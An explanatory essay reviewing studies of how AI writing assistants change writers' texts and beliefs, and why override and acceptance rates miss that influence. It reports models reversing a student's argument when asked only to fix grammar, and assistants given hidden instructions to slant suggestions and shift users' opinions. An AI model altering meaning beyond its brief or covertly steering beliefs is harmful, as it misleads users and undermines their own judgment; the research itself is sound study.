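In 2021 a student wrote in an essay on self-driving cars that perhaps America was not ready for them, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When researchers told Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it reversed the student's reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

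*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and language models revised the same 86 essays. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and then revised it. They did this before ChatGPT existed, so their revisions show what they would have changed without it. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, with instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay. The models changed the essays more than the students had, and mostly in one direction, whereas the students' revisions went in many directions. This happened even when the models were told to correct the grammar or make minimal edits.

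The expert's comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they might have led the models to change the argument. But the comments can't be the whole explanation, because the models made the essays even more alike without them.

It is less clear how much of the movement was a change of meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the movement by converting each essay into numbers, which reflect style as well as argument. Models that were supposed to make minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. Turning "I worry about accidents" into "accidents remain a serious concern" would change the numbers but not the claim. The researchers say models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but their measures of the edited essays don't include how often an essay switched sides.

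They also ran an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 45 had no AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked, so access to AI was random but the amount of use was not. Of those 55, 28 used it for less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write anything. The rest relied on it heavily, and the share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among them than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the people without AI had written neutral essays, about 51% of the heavy users would have done so.

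Participants were randomly assigned to have access to the model or not, but those with access chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the headline figure leaves out the light users. It therefore shows that heavy use was correlated with neutral essays in this group, but doesn't establish that the model made people neutral.

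### Stronger opinions

A much larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI made people's writing sound more opinionated. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote a paragraph on each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their finished text. The participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI.

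On scales from 0 to 100, readers judged the writers of the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, as well as more optimistic and less angry. Across 20 scales, the changes averaged 4.8 points when the model rewrote the person's own paragraph and 10.5 points when it had only the rating.

The writers could have corrected this, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually very lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme, the average answer was only 35 out of 100. Either the writers didn't notice the change in their own paragraphs or they thought the clearer writing was worth the change.

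The neutral essays and the more extreme paragraphs may be compatible. Röttger and colleagues always told the model what the person thought, while the people writing about money could give it only the question. A model may state someone's opinion more forcefully when it knows that opinion, and set out both sides when it doesn't. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the woman with the prescription would get a firmer letter by telling the assistant she wants to stop the tablets than by asking it whether she should.

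### Posts that lean one way

Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* report that assistants with a deliberate slant can shift both what people write and their attitudes. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested models without telling them to take a side. They asked nine models, most of them small and free to download, to improve real Twitter posts on subjects such as abortion, feminism and atheism while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered its users a similar tool for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

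The researchers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with a set of programs trained on posts by people. A model's lean on a topic is the average of:

change = score after editing − score before editing

They used equal numbers of posts from each side where they could. Suppose a post for gun control scores 0.80 and one against it scores 0.20. If an edit made both more forceful, moving them to 0.90 and 0.10, the changes would cancel out. If they moved to 0.90 and 0.25, the average change would be +0.075, a lean towards gun control. Models can therefore make people sound more extreme, as Röttger and colleagues found, and also shift posts towards one side.

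Edits by models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same direction. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, the edits favoured feminism, gun control and legal marijuana, and opposed atheism and the death penalty. A few combinations of model and topic showed no significant lean. The opinions a model gave when asked only roughly predicted the direction of its edits (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models gave favourable opinions but edited posts in the opposite direction.

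These measurements use real edits, but no person judged whether the edits changed the posts' meaning. If the posts on one side of an issue tend to be better written, tidying up any post could shift its score from the scoring programs towards that side, even if its meaning stayed the same. Nobody chose whether to publish the edited posts either. Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edits that switched sides, because users would be unlikely to post them, and got similar results when they included them.

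A company can also make an assistant favor one side with a line of hidden instructions. The social network X has a button that makes the chatbot Grok explain other people's posts. When Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature for 78 posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by about 24 percentage points. They traced about 20 of those points to a single instruction to challenge mainstream narratives.

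### From posts to public opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated what would happen if many people on a social network used such a tool. In their model, which adapts a standard one from sociology, everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it in each round:

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion in the posts they see

The number s is a person's stubbornness. Without AI, people post what they think. With AI, people see an edited version, their views move a little towards it, and they then write posts that the AI edits again.

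In a simple case, everyone is equally stubborn, connected people influence each other equally, and each edit moves an opinion by a fixed fraction p of the distance towards the view the AI favours. The long-run shift in average opinion is then a multiple of the shift from editing everyone's original opinions once:

long-run shift / one-off shift = (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s) × p)

If s is 0.3 and p is 0.1, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so a one-off shift of 4 points on a 100-point scale would grow to nearly 8. If s is 0.8, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.82, or about 0.24, and the same shift would shrink to about 1 point. People's stubbornness largely determines whether the network amplifies or dampens the lean.

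The researchers also ran the model on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the edits they had measured from one of Google's Gemma models. When 60% of users let Gemma edit all their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, the largest ratio in the settings they tried. A ratio can be high just because the one-off shift is tiny.

The simulation used real data for the edits and the connections between users, but not for the users' opinions, their stubbornness or the 60% figure. It also assumes that people keep drifting towards whatever they read. The results show how small biases could add up, but they are not evidence that public opinion has moved.

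### Less variety

Assistants can also make a population's writing more uniform. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 2,000 Reddit stories and computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that the variance in the texts' complexity scores fell by 21% to 50%. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so texts typically ended up about 11% to 29% closer to the average complexity.

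There were exceptions. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, and Gemini's rephrasing of the Reddit stories made no significant difference.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked about 780,000 stories, abstracts and local news articles that people had published since 2018. Variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, but AI may not be the only reason. The abstracts had already been growing more alike for years. The news articles became more uniform as soon as ChatGPT came out, when few journalists could have been using it, and the share of AI-written articles did not significantly predict the change. The polishing experiment is better evidence because the models were the only thing that changed.

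Because 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, they conclude that polishing keeps the core content. This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, but this kind of score mostly reflects what a text is about. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" use the same words and would probably score as very similar, so a polished text could reverse the writer's argument and still score high. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits with students' own revisions, so a change that is small in absolute terms could still look large by comparison. Together, the two studies suggest that polishing usually keeps the subject and most of the content, but doesn't reliably keep the writer's position.

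Polishing also made it harder to tell a writer's political party from the text. When Sourati and colleagues had programs guess the party, polishing with GPT-3.5 lowered their accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.59; random guessing would score 0.49. The programs also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often after polishing. If style alone caused that increase, it may also explain some of the lean that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured with similar programs.

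### The questions scientists ask

A grant proposal sets out a question that a scientist wants funded. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities and 131,000 published summaries of funded projects. The proposals and projects involved the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), two of the main public funders of research in the United States. The researchers estimated AI use from word frequencies. They also measured how much each summary differed from the projects that the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the summaries from least to most distinctive.

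Summaries with more signs of AI use were less distinctive. Among funded projects, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five places out of 100 at the NSF and four at the NIH. The drop doesn't seem to come from more conventional wording, because distinctiveness barely changed when a model rewrote summaries from 2021.

This correlation is fairly informative. Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same scientist, so the result can't simply mean that less original scientists use more AI. It could still mean that scientists turn to AI when a project is routine, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who sees strong signs of AI in a proposal can therefore expect it to be slightly closer to last year's winners, but can't conclude that the scientist would have asked a more unusual question without AI.

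At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded, but the NSF data showed no such link. If scientists believe AI helps them win grants, they have a reason to keep using it even if it narrows their questions.

AI may also affect what reviewers ask of finished research. A detection program classified 21% of the reviews for a major machine learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same papers, about 9,000 in all. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher on average. They focused less on whether the work was clear or important and more on whether others could reproduce it or apply it on a larger scale. The papers' quality can't explain the higher scores, since both groups reviewed the same papers, but reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be more lenient to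 begin with.

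## Do writing assistants change what writers believe?

To find out whether an assistant changes opinions as well as texts, researchers have to ask people what they think after they finish writing, because a letter can sound more decided than its writer is. If the woman with the prescription lets an assistant end a sentence to her sister with "stop taking them", she may still be undecided when she next opens the packet.

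Two studies, with about 4,100 participants between them, have tested whether writing assistants change what writers believe. In both, the researchers gave a language model hidden instructions to take one side.

### A post about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to what looked like a Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. They chose the topic because it is easy to write about and not so controversial that most people won't change their minds. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant set up to argue that social media is good, and 491 to write with one set up to argue that it is bad.

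Whenever a writer with an assistant paused for three-quarters of a second, the program sent their text to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. A suggestion of at least two sentences then appeared letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the Tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

The program added an instruction before the writer's text, such as "Explain why social media is good for society", and removed it before anyone saw the result. In early trials this wasn't enough, because the suggestions switched sides when the writer argued firmly for the other view. So the researchers put a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges later rated a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences took the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the writer had started.

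The researchers also had 500 people judge the posts, sentence by sentence. Among people who wrote alone, 28% of sentences called social media good and 38% called it bad. Sentences by people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to call it good, and sentences by people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to call it bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds and not shares. If 2.04 is a ratio of odds, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, and not to 57%:

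0.28 / 0.72 × 2.04 = 0.79, and 0.79 / (1 + 0.79) = 44%

People could have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since they were earning $1.50 for the task. But they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting anything, and accepted only 11.5% whole. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the posts by 0.29 on average. The difference was 0.38 among people who spent less than 160 seconds writing, and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Haste therefore seems to have added to the effect without being the whole cause. (People chose how long to spend, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the subject.)

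### From the post to the survey

After writing, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers placed it after other questions so that people would feel less pressure to repeat what they had just written. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers about as far in the other direction (d = 0.19).

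Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, meaning opinion change caused by a model that makes some views easier to express than others. In ordinary persuasion, someone composes a message to convince an audience, but a writing assistant's suggestions may favor one view by accident and differ from writer to writer.

The posts shifted by d = 0.5, more than twice as far as the writers' opinions. Anyone who inferred the writers' beliefs from their posts would therefore overestimate how much the assistants had changed those beliefs.

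The control group had no assistant, so a comparison with it can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having any assistant. Comparing the two assisted groups isolates the slant, because they used the same tool and differed only in its hidden instructions. Their views moved in opposite directions, so the slant must have caused the difference between them.

The researchers waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before joining the discussion, because stating a view before the task might have made them feel bound to defend it. Even these recollections had shifted towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people apparently remembered their new opinion as one they had always held.

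### Standardised testing

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance. Dolan (2026) describes the paper in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

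In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without an assistant. Everyone then took a survey that asked their opinion on testing, along with questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

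People who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. The scale ran from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A half-point difference could arise without anyone switching sides, for example if half the participants moved one step, perhaps from "not sure" to a mild yes, and the rest didn't move.

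The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influenced people partly by leading them to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, makes the more cautious claim that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence.

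The cautious version is easier to defend because the list and the assistant differed in several ways. People read the list once, before writing, whereas the assistant's suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and continued sentences they had started. Someone who had just mentioned university admissions could immediately get an argument about admissions. The list might have worked better if the researchers had shown each item at a suitable point in the essay, even if writers couldn't insert it. The experiment therefore shows that how an argument reaches a writer matters, but not that inserting it into the essay made the difference.

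### Opinions measured weeks earlier

For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. By the time they wrote, participants would have had less reason to defend their earlier answers, and many had probably forgotten the exact number they chose. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the model suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the American constitution.

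Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. The control group's opinions didn't move, so the passage of time, the news or the act of writing an essay can't easily explain the change.

Random assignment would have allowed a fair comparison even without the earlier answers, but those answers also let researchers measure change in the same people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the people with an assistant average 3.4 afterwards and the control group averages 3.0. If the two groups had started at 3.1 and 3.0 by chance, a quarter of that gap would have been there already, and researchers could see this by checking where each group began. The earlier answers matter even more when researchers look at only some of the people in a group.

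Each study also tested something the other didn't. Jakesch and colleagues pushed people in both directions, but on only one topic. The second experiment covered four topics, including some that deeply divide Americans. But as Dolan describes it, the model took only one side on each topic, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant that defended the death penalty would have moved people as far as one that opposed it.

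### People who accepted nothing

In the experiment on testing, about 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but according to Dolan, their opinions shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also reports a shift across all the topics among people who used none of the suggested text.

Williams-Ceci's words to Dolan are less clear. She said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could describe an average over everyone. If 70% of people moved by 0.7 points and the other 30% didn't move at all, the average shift would still be about half a point. But she then said that merely seeing the suggestions may be enough, which follows only if the people who didn't accept them also changed their minds.

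Even then, the comparison needs care, because people chose whether to use the suggestions, as they did in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. Those who refused may have differed from the control group from the start, and nobody knows which members of the control group would have refused, because they never had the choice.

The bias could be in either direction. In this invented example, half of all participants oppose testing and would rate it 2, and half support it and would rate it 4, for an average of 3. In both rows of the table, 30% of participants refuse every suggestion.

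| Who refuses more often | Opponents who refuse | Supporters who refuse | Refusers' average if the assistant has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 40% | 20% | 2.67 |
| Supporters | 20% | 40% | 3.33 |

Suppose the refusers average 3.4 after writing and the control group averages 3.0, a gap of 0.4 points in both rows. In the first row, the refusers have moved by about 0.73 points, so the gap understates the change by nearly half. In the second, they have moved by only 0.07 points, and most of the gap existed before they started writing.

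The first row seems more likely. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, although the researchers judged disagreement from participants' recollections, which had shifted towards the assistant's side. People who refuse suggestions may also hold firmer opinions, which would make them harder to sway. But someone who strongly supports testing may have plenty to say and not need help, as in the second row.

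Measuring opinions beforehand largely removes this problem, because researchers can compare each refuser's later answer with her earlier one. They can't check whether the refusers would have changed their minds during those weeks anyway. But this is unlikely, because the control group as a whole did not shift, so the people in it who would have refused would have had to move one way while everyone else moved the other.

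So a shift among participants who refused the suggestions is plausible, and it is better supported if it also holds in the second experiment. But the 30% is a share of participants, so it doesn't show how much of the total influence reached people without their accepting anything. Researchers could estimate that by showing everyone the same suggestions and randomly disabling the Tab key for half of them.

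Writers can also refuse every suggestion without ignoring them. In the social media experiment, about one person in four accepted nothing, but nearly all of these people must have seen suggestions whenever they stopped to think. *Reactive Writers* combines a new analysis of 1,291 sessions from that experiment with interviews of 19 people who had just used a similar assistant. One interviewee, a trained writer, disliked the suggestions enough to type quickly and stop them appearing. Others rejected a suggestion but kept thinking about it, including one who then wanted to put a personal "spin" on the idea.

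### What people noticed

Most people in the social media experiment did not object to the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. In the later study, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them balanced and reasonable, according to Science News.

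The question covers two things at once. A person could agree with the statement because they found the suggestion about the death penalty reasonable, even though it is one-sided. Some of those who agreed may therefore have noticed the slant but not thought it worth complaining about.

Most people also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the social media experiment, 34% of those who agreed with the assistant said that it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed with it. Many of those who denied it may have been right, because a rise from 35% to 45% in the share who call social media good could come from as few as one person in ten changing their answer. The averages show that some people changed their minds, and some of them probably didn't realise it, but the averages can't show that any particular person who denied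 being influenced was mistaken.

The interviews show how writers could sincerely misjudge whether an assistant influenced them. One participant in *Reactive Writers* said the assistant had no influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another had planned to write mainly about the good side of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Neither participant chose which ideas the assistant offered, though both could reject any sentence.

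### Warnings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before the task and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in people's views. The researchers had expected telling people to help, partly because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

The experiment may have missed a modest benefit from warning people. If the 1,097 people were divided equally among a control group and three groups with an assistant (one with no warning, one warned beforehand and one given an explanation afterwards), each group would contain about 274 people. A difference of less than about 0.17 standard deviations between two groups could then easily be due to chance. If the assistant moved opinions by 0.4 standard deviations, a warning that removed a third of the effect could go undetected, though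 one that removed most of it would probably have been detected.

Röttger and colleagues similarly found that warning writers about ordinary, uninstructed models had no reliable effect on how often they edited the model's paragraph or preferred it to their own. The 669 new participants did the same editing task as before, but some had to acknowledge a notice, for instance that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. The experiment measured what people did with a text, so it can't show whether a warning protects their opinions.

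### Why writing might change a belief

The simplest explanation is that people learned something from the suggestions. Someone who had never considered that social media can reunite old friends may reasonably think better of it afterwards. If new information explained the whole effect, the list of arguments should have changed opinions about as much as the assistant did.

Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three other explanations, all from older research on how writing affects attitudes. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having said something that doesn't fit what one thinks. A person who has just written in favour of testing can relieve it by reporting a more favourable opinion. The second is self-perception theory, which holds that people partly work out what they think by looking at what they have done, especially if they had no firm view to begin with. A person who has just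 written an essay in favour of testing may conclude that she supports it. The third is biased scanning. Writing about one side brings its arguments to mind, and they are still in the writer's mind when she answers the survey.

The experiments weren't designed to tell these apart, as Williams-Ceci says, but each explanation leads one to expect a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | People who accepted nothing | A list of the same arguments | Learning that the assistant is biased |
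|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Shift if they read the suggestions | Works about as well | Should help if they discount the arguments |
| Dissonance | Shift only if their own words leaned | Works less well | Should help by giving them an excuse |
| Self-perception | Shift only if their own words leaned | Works less well | Should help if they discount what they wrote |
| Biased scanning | Shift if the suggestions directed their thoughts | Works less well | May not help |
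| What happened | Shifted | Worked less well | Did not measurably help |

Biased scanning fits best, because telling people about a slant doesn't bring the missing arguments to mind. *Reactive Writers* also describes people whose attention went to the assistant's ideas before they had finished forming their own. One said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without it. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Based on their pauses, people who wrote alone would have had suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. Those using the assistant probably spent the extra time reading and judging its suggestions.

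Dissonance and self-perception remain possible explanations, because people who accept no suggestions may still write a slanted essay. In the same analysis, the odds that someone wrote about a topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high if the assistant had suggested it at least once. As with the similar figures in the last section, part of this link may arise because the assistant follows the writer's lead. But if people in the testing experiment who accepted no suggestions filled their essays with the assistant's points in their own words, writing those essays could have changed their minds through dissonance or self-perception. Judges could check this by rating those essays separately.

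Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against new information as the explanation, but it is weak. Their participants' posts favoured the assistant's side to about the same degree from the first sentence to the last, whereas people persuaded by arguments should favour it more as they write. However, a suggestion can change the first sentence directly, whether or not it has convinced the writer. A proper test would have measured participants' opinions, not just their sentences, at several points during the task.

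They also considered whether people deferred to the assistant as they might to a respected colleague. Most participants thought it had expertise. Even among those who disagreed with it, only 15% said it lacked knowledge. One person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* said the assistant's vocabulary made it sound like someone who had researched the subject, and "started believing in it". After about four sentences, this person was pressing Tab without reading the whole suggestion. But the researchers found little sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to agree.

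None of these explanations accounts well for people who argue against the assistant's suggestions. Two of the people interviewed disagreed with suggestions and wrote against them on the same topic. If thinking about one side's arguments makes those arguments more convincing, people like these should become firmer in their original view. The average opinion can shift towards the assistant's even if some people move away from it, so an assistant could push people further apart while moving the average only slightly.

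### Would an ordinary assistant do the same?

All of the attitude results above come from models instructed to take a side. Commercial models also favor a side, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found when they measured edits, but usually less strongly. The two closest studies of unmodified models did not test whether writers' views on their topic changed. Röttger and colleagues measured what readers thought the writers believed. Abdulhai and colleagues gave participants questionnaires before and after they wrote about money and happiness, but asked about AI and creativity.

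The closest to a null result comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that a neutral chatbot changed users' attitudes no more than a search page did. However, their participants were researching a topic without an assistant completing their sentences.

A rough calculation suggests that an ordinary assistant's effect would be hard to detect. In the social media experiment, 86% of the complete suggestions took the intended side and at most 6% took the other, a difference of at least 80 percentage points. If an ordinary model favours one side by 55% to 45%, a difference of 10 points, and opinions shift in proportion to the slant, the effect would be about an eighth as large, or d = 0.025 instead of 0.2. An experiment would need about 25,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. But opinions may not shift in proportion. People might ignore a faint slant altogether, or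 they might notice and resist a strong slant but not a faint one.

Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. For that to happen, the changes would have to last until polling day and affect how people vote. Neither study measured votes, and both asked for opinions soon after people had finished writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary but didn't test this. That would make sense if biased scanning is the main cause, because people should think of the other side's arguments again once they finish the essay.

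Each participant used an assistant for only one essay. Regular use could make the influence stronger, as Epstein expects of search suggestions, or people might learn to ignore the assistant. The participants were also paid volunteers in online studies, with nothing at stake in a paragraph about fracking. The woman writing to her sister would probably think harder about a sentence on whether to stop her tablets, but she may be less sure of her opinion than most people are of theirs on the death penalty.

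The two studies also share four researchers: Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman. The second study repeats the main result of the first with new topics and newer models, and preregistration makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. Still, an independent replication would be a stronger check, particularly one that used a current, unmodified assistant.

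## Why do override rates miss this influence, and what would measure it?

A hospital can count how often doctors reject an AI system's recommendations, but a fair number of rejections doesn't show that the doctors are in charge. In the social media experiment, writers typed most of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's suggestions, yet their posts and opinions still moved towards the assistant's side.

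### Overrides, acceptance and weight on advice

The override rate and the acceptance rate are both simple shares:

override rate = recommendations rejected or changed / all recommendations

acceptance rate = suggestions taken / all suggestions shown

If people must follow or reject each recommendation, the two rates add up to 100%. Writing suggestions don't divide as clearly into followed and rejected, because most of them disappear when the writer keeps typing.

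Weight on advice is a measure of how far someone moves towards a recommendation. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives the usual formula:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the woman with the prescription guesses that her ten-year risk of a heart attack is 10%. A program estimates 20%, and she settles on 14%. Her weight on advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the program, and 1 means she adopted its estimate.

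The fraction is undefined if her first guess matches the advice, and erratic if the two are close. If she had started at 19% and ended at 22%, her weight would be 3. Researchers therefore trim the data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the advice was less than five units from the person's first forecast, and limits all weights to the range from 0 to 1. The average weights were 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Another method, which gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast, put the weight on the human expert at 0.55.

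A high override rate doesn't mean that people use their control well. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and most of those rejections were mistakes. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials (28% of the correct advice) and incorrect advice in 9.7% (39% of the incorrect advice). They followed the AI when it was right, or rejected it when it was wrong, in 63.9% of trials. They would have done better by always following the AI, which was right in 75% of trials.

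### Nothing to reject

These measures come from research on human advice. In psychology's judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of AI-assisted decisions have typically put the AI in the advisor's place. This lets researchers treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's output.

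*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person can make their own prediction about each case and looks at the AI's recommendation before deciding. The paper calls reliance "difficult to conceive of" without such assumptions.

Neither assumption fits the woman when she types "atorvastatin" and the list appears. The list doesn't recommend a decision, and she may not have a question of her own yet, so there is no initial answer to put into the formula. A researcher could ask her to write down her question before she sees the list, but having to form one would probably make the list influence her less than it influences people who arrive without a question.

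The override rate can stay the same while the influence of search suggestions grows. In an invented example, 100 patients at a clinic search for a drug and then ask the clinic's AI system about it. The system recommends a different drug to everyone who asks about side effects, and patients reject 10% of its recommendations, whatever they are. Without search suggestions, 30 patients ask about side effects, and with them 55 do. The suggestions cause the system to recommend switching to 25 more patients, but the override rate is 10% either way.

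If the 25 steered patients became suspicious and rejected 30% of their recommendations, while the other 75 still rejected 10%, the overall override rate would rise to 15%. But the clinic would notice the increase only if it knew the rate would otherwise have been 10%, and it might just as easily conclude that its AI system had got worse.

An institution can also settle what question its staff will answer before they see any recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. If a program ranks patients for extra care by their predicted cost, a nurse can overrule its rankings of half the individual patients without having any say in whether cost is a sensible measure of need.

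### What the writing logs looked like

In Jakesch and colleagues' logs, writers accepted no text from the assistant in 63% of their sentences, accepted 11.5% whole, and wrote the other 25% or so with it, usually by starting a sentence and accepting the rest. The model wrote more than three-quarters of the post for only one person in ten. Counting every sentence without accepted text as an override would give a rate of 63%, about twice the rate in the *Modalities* experiment.

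Meanwhile, each assistant moved the average post by 0.29 on the scale from −1 to 1. The sentences people accepted whole can't explain all of this. Suppose every one of them took the assistant's side, and replaced a sentence that would on average have been neutral. Each would then have moved by one point:

0.115 × 1 = 0.115, and 0.115 / 0.29 = 40%

(People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, not neutral, but this cancels out when the favourable and critical assistants are averaged.)

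The sentences people wrote jointly with the assistant could account for much of the rest. The assistants' suggestions supported the intended side in 86% of complete sentences and 62% of endings. If the text people accepted was about as slanted as the text they saw, the two kinds of sentence together could account for 0.20 to 0.25 of the 0.29. The true figure is probably lower, because people who agreed with the assistant accepted more, and some of them would have written something similar anyway. The remaining shift would have to come from sentences people typed themselves.

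Acceptance therefore matters, and Jakesch and colleagues also report that the assistants strongly influenced people who accepted suggestions often. But the acceptance rate alone would not have revealed the slant, because an assistant that argued for both sides equally could have produced the same 63%, 25% and 11.5%. To find the slant, the researchers needed judges to read the posts and a control group to compare them with.

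### Withholding suggestions at random

A search company could measure this influence by hiding suggestions from a random group of users and comparing the questions they ask with those of users who see suggestions.

| Question | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I really need it? | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| What are the side effects? | 30 | 55 | +25 |
| What dose should I take? | 20 | 15 | −5 |

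Statisticians summarise a comparison like this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

distance = ½ × (20 + 25 + 5) = 25 out of 100, or 25%

The formula halves the sum because each person who changes question is counted twice, once in the question they left and once in the one they joined. If the two groups would otherwise have asked the same things, at least 25% of the people who saw suggestions must have changed their question, because the side-effects question gained 25 people who can only have come from the other two.

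The acceptance rate could give a quite different picture. Suppose 40 of the 55 people who asked about side effects clicked a suggestion, but 30 of them would have typed the same question anyway. Suppose the other 15 read the list, clicked nothing and typed a question about muscle pain that they would not have thought of without it. Only ten of the 40 clicks would then have changed a question, and the acceptance rate would miss the 15 people whose questions changed without a click. Some of the writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* did take up ideas from suggestions they had rejected.

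*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar comparison for ordinary recommendations. In some of its data, people never gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers used a control group without AI to estimate how many would have agreed with it anyway:

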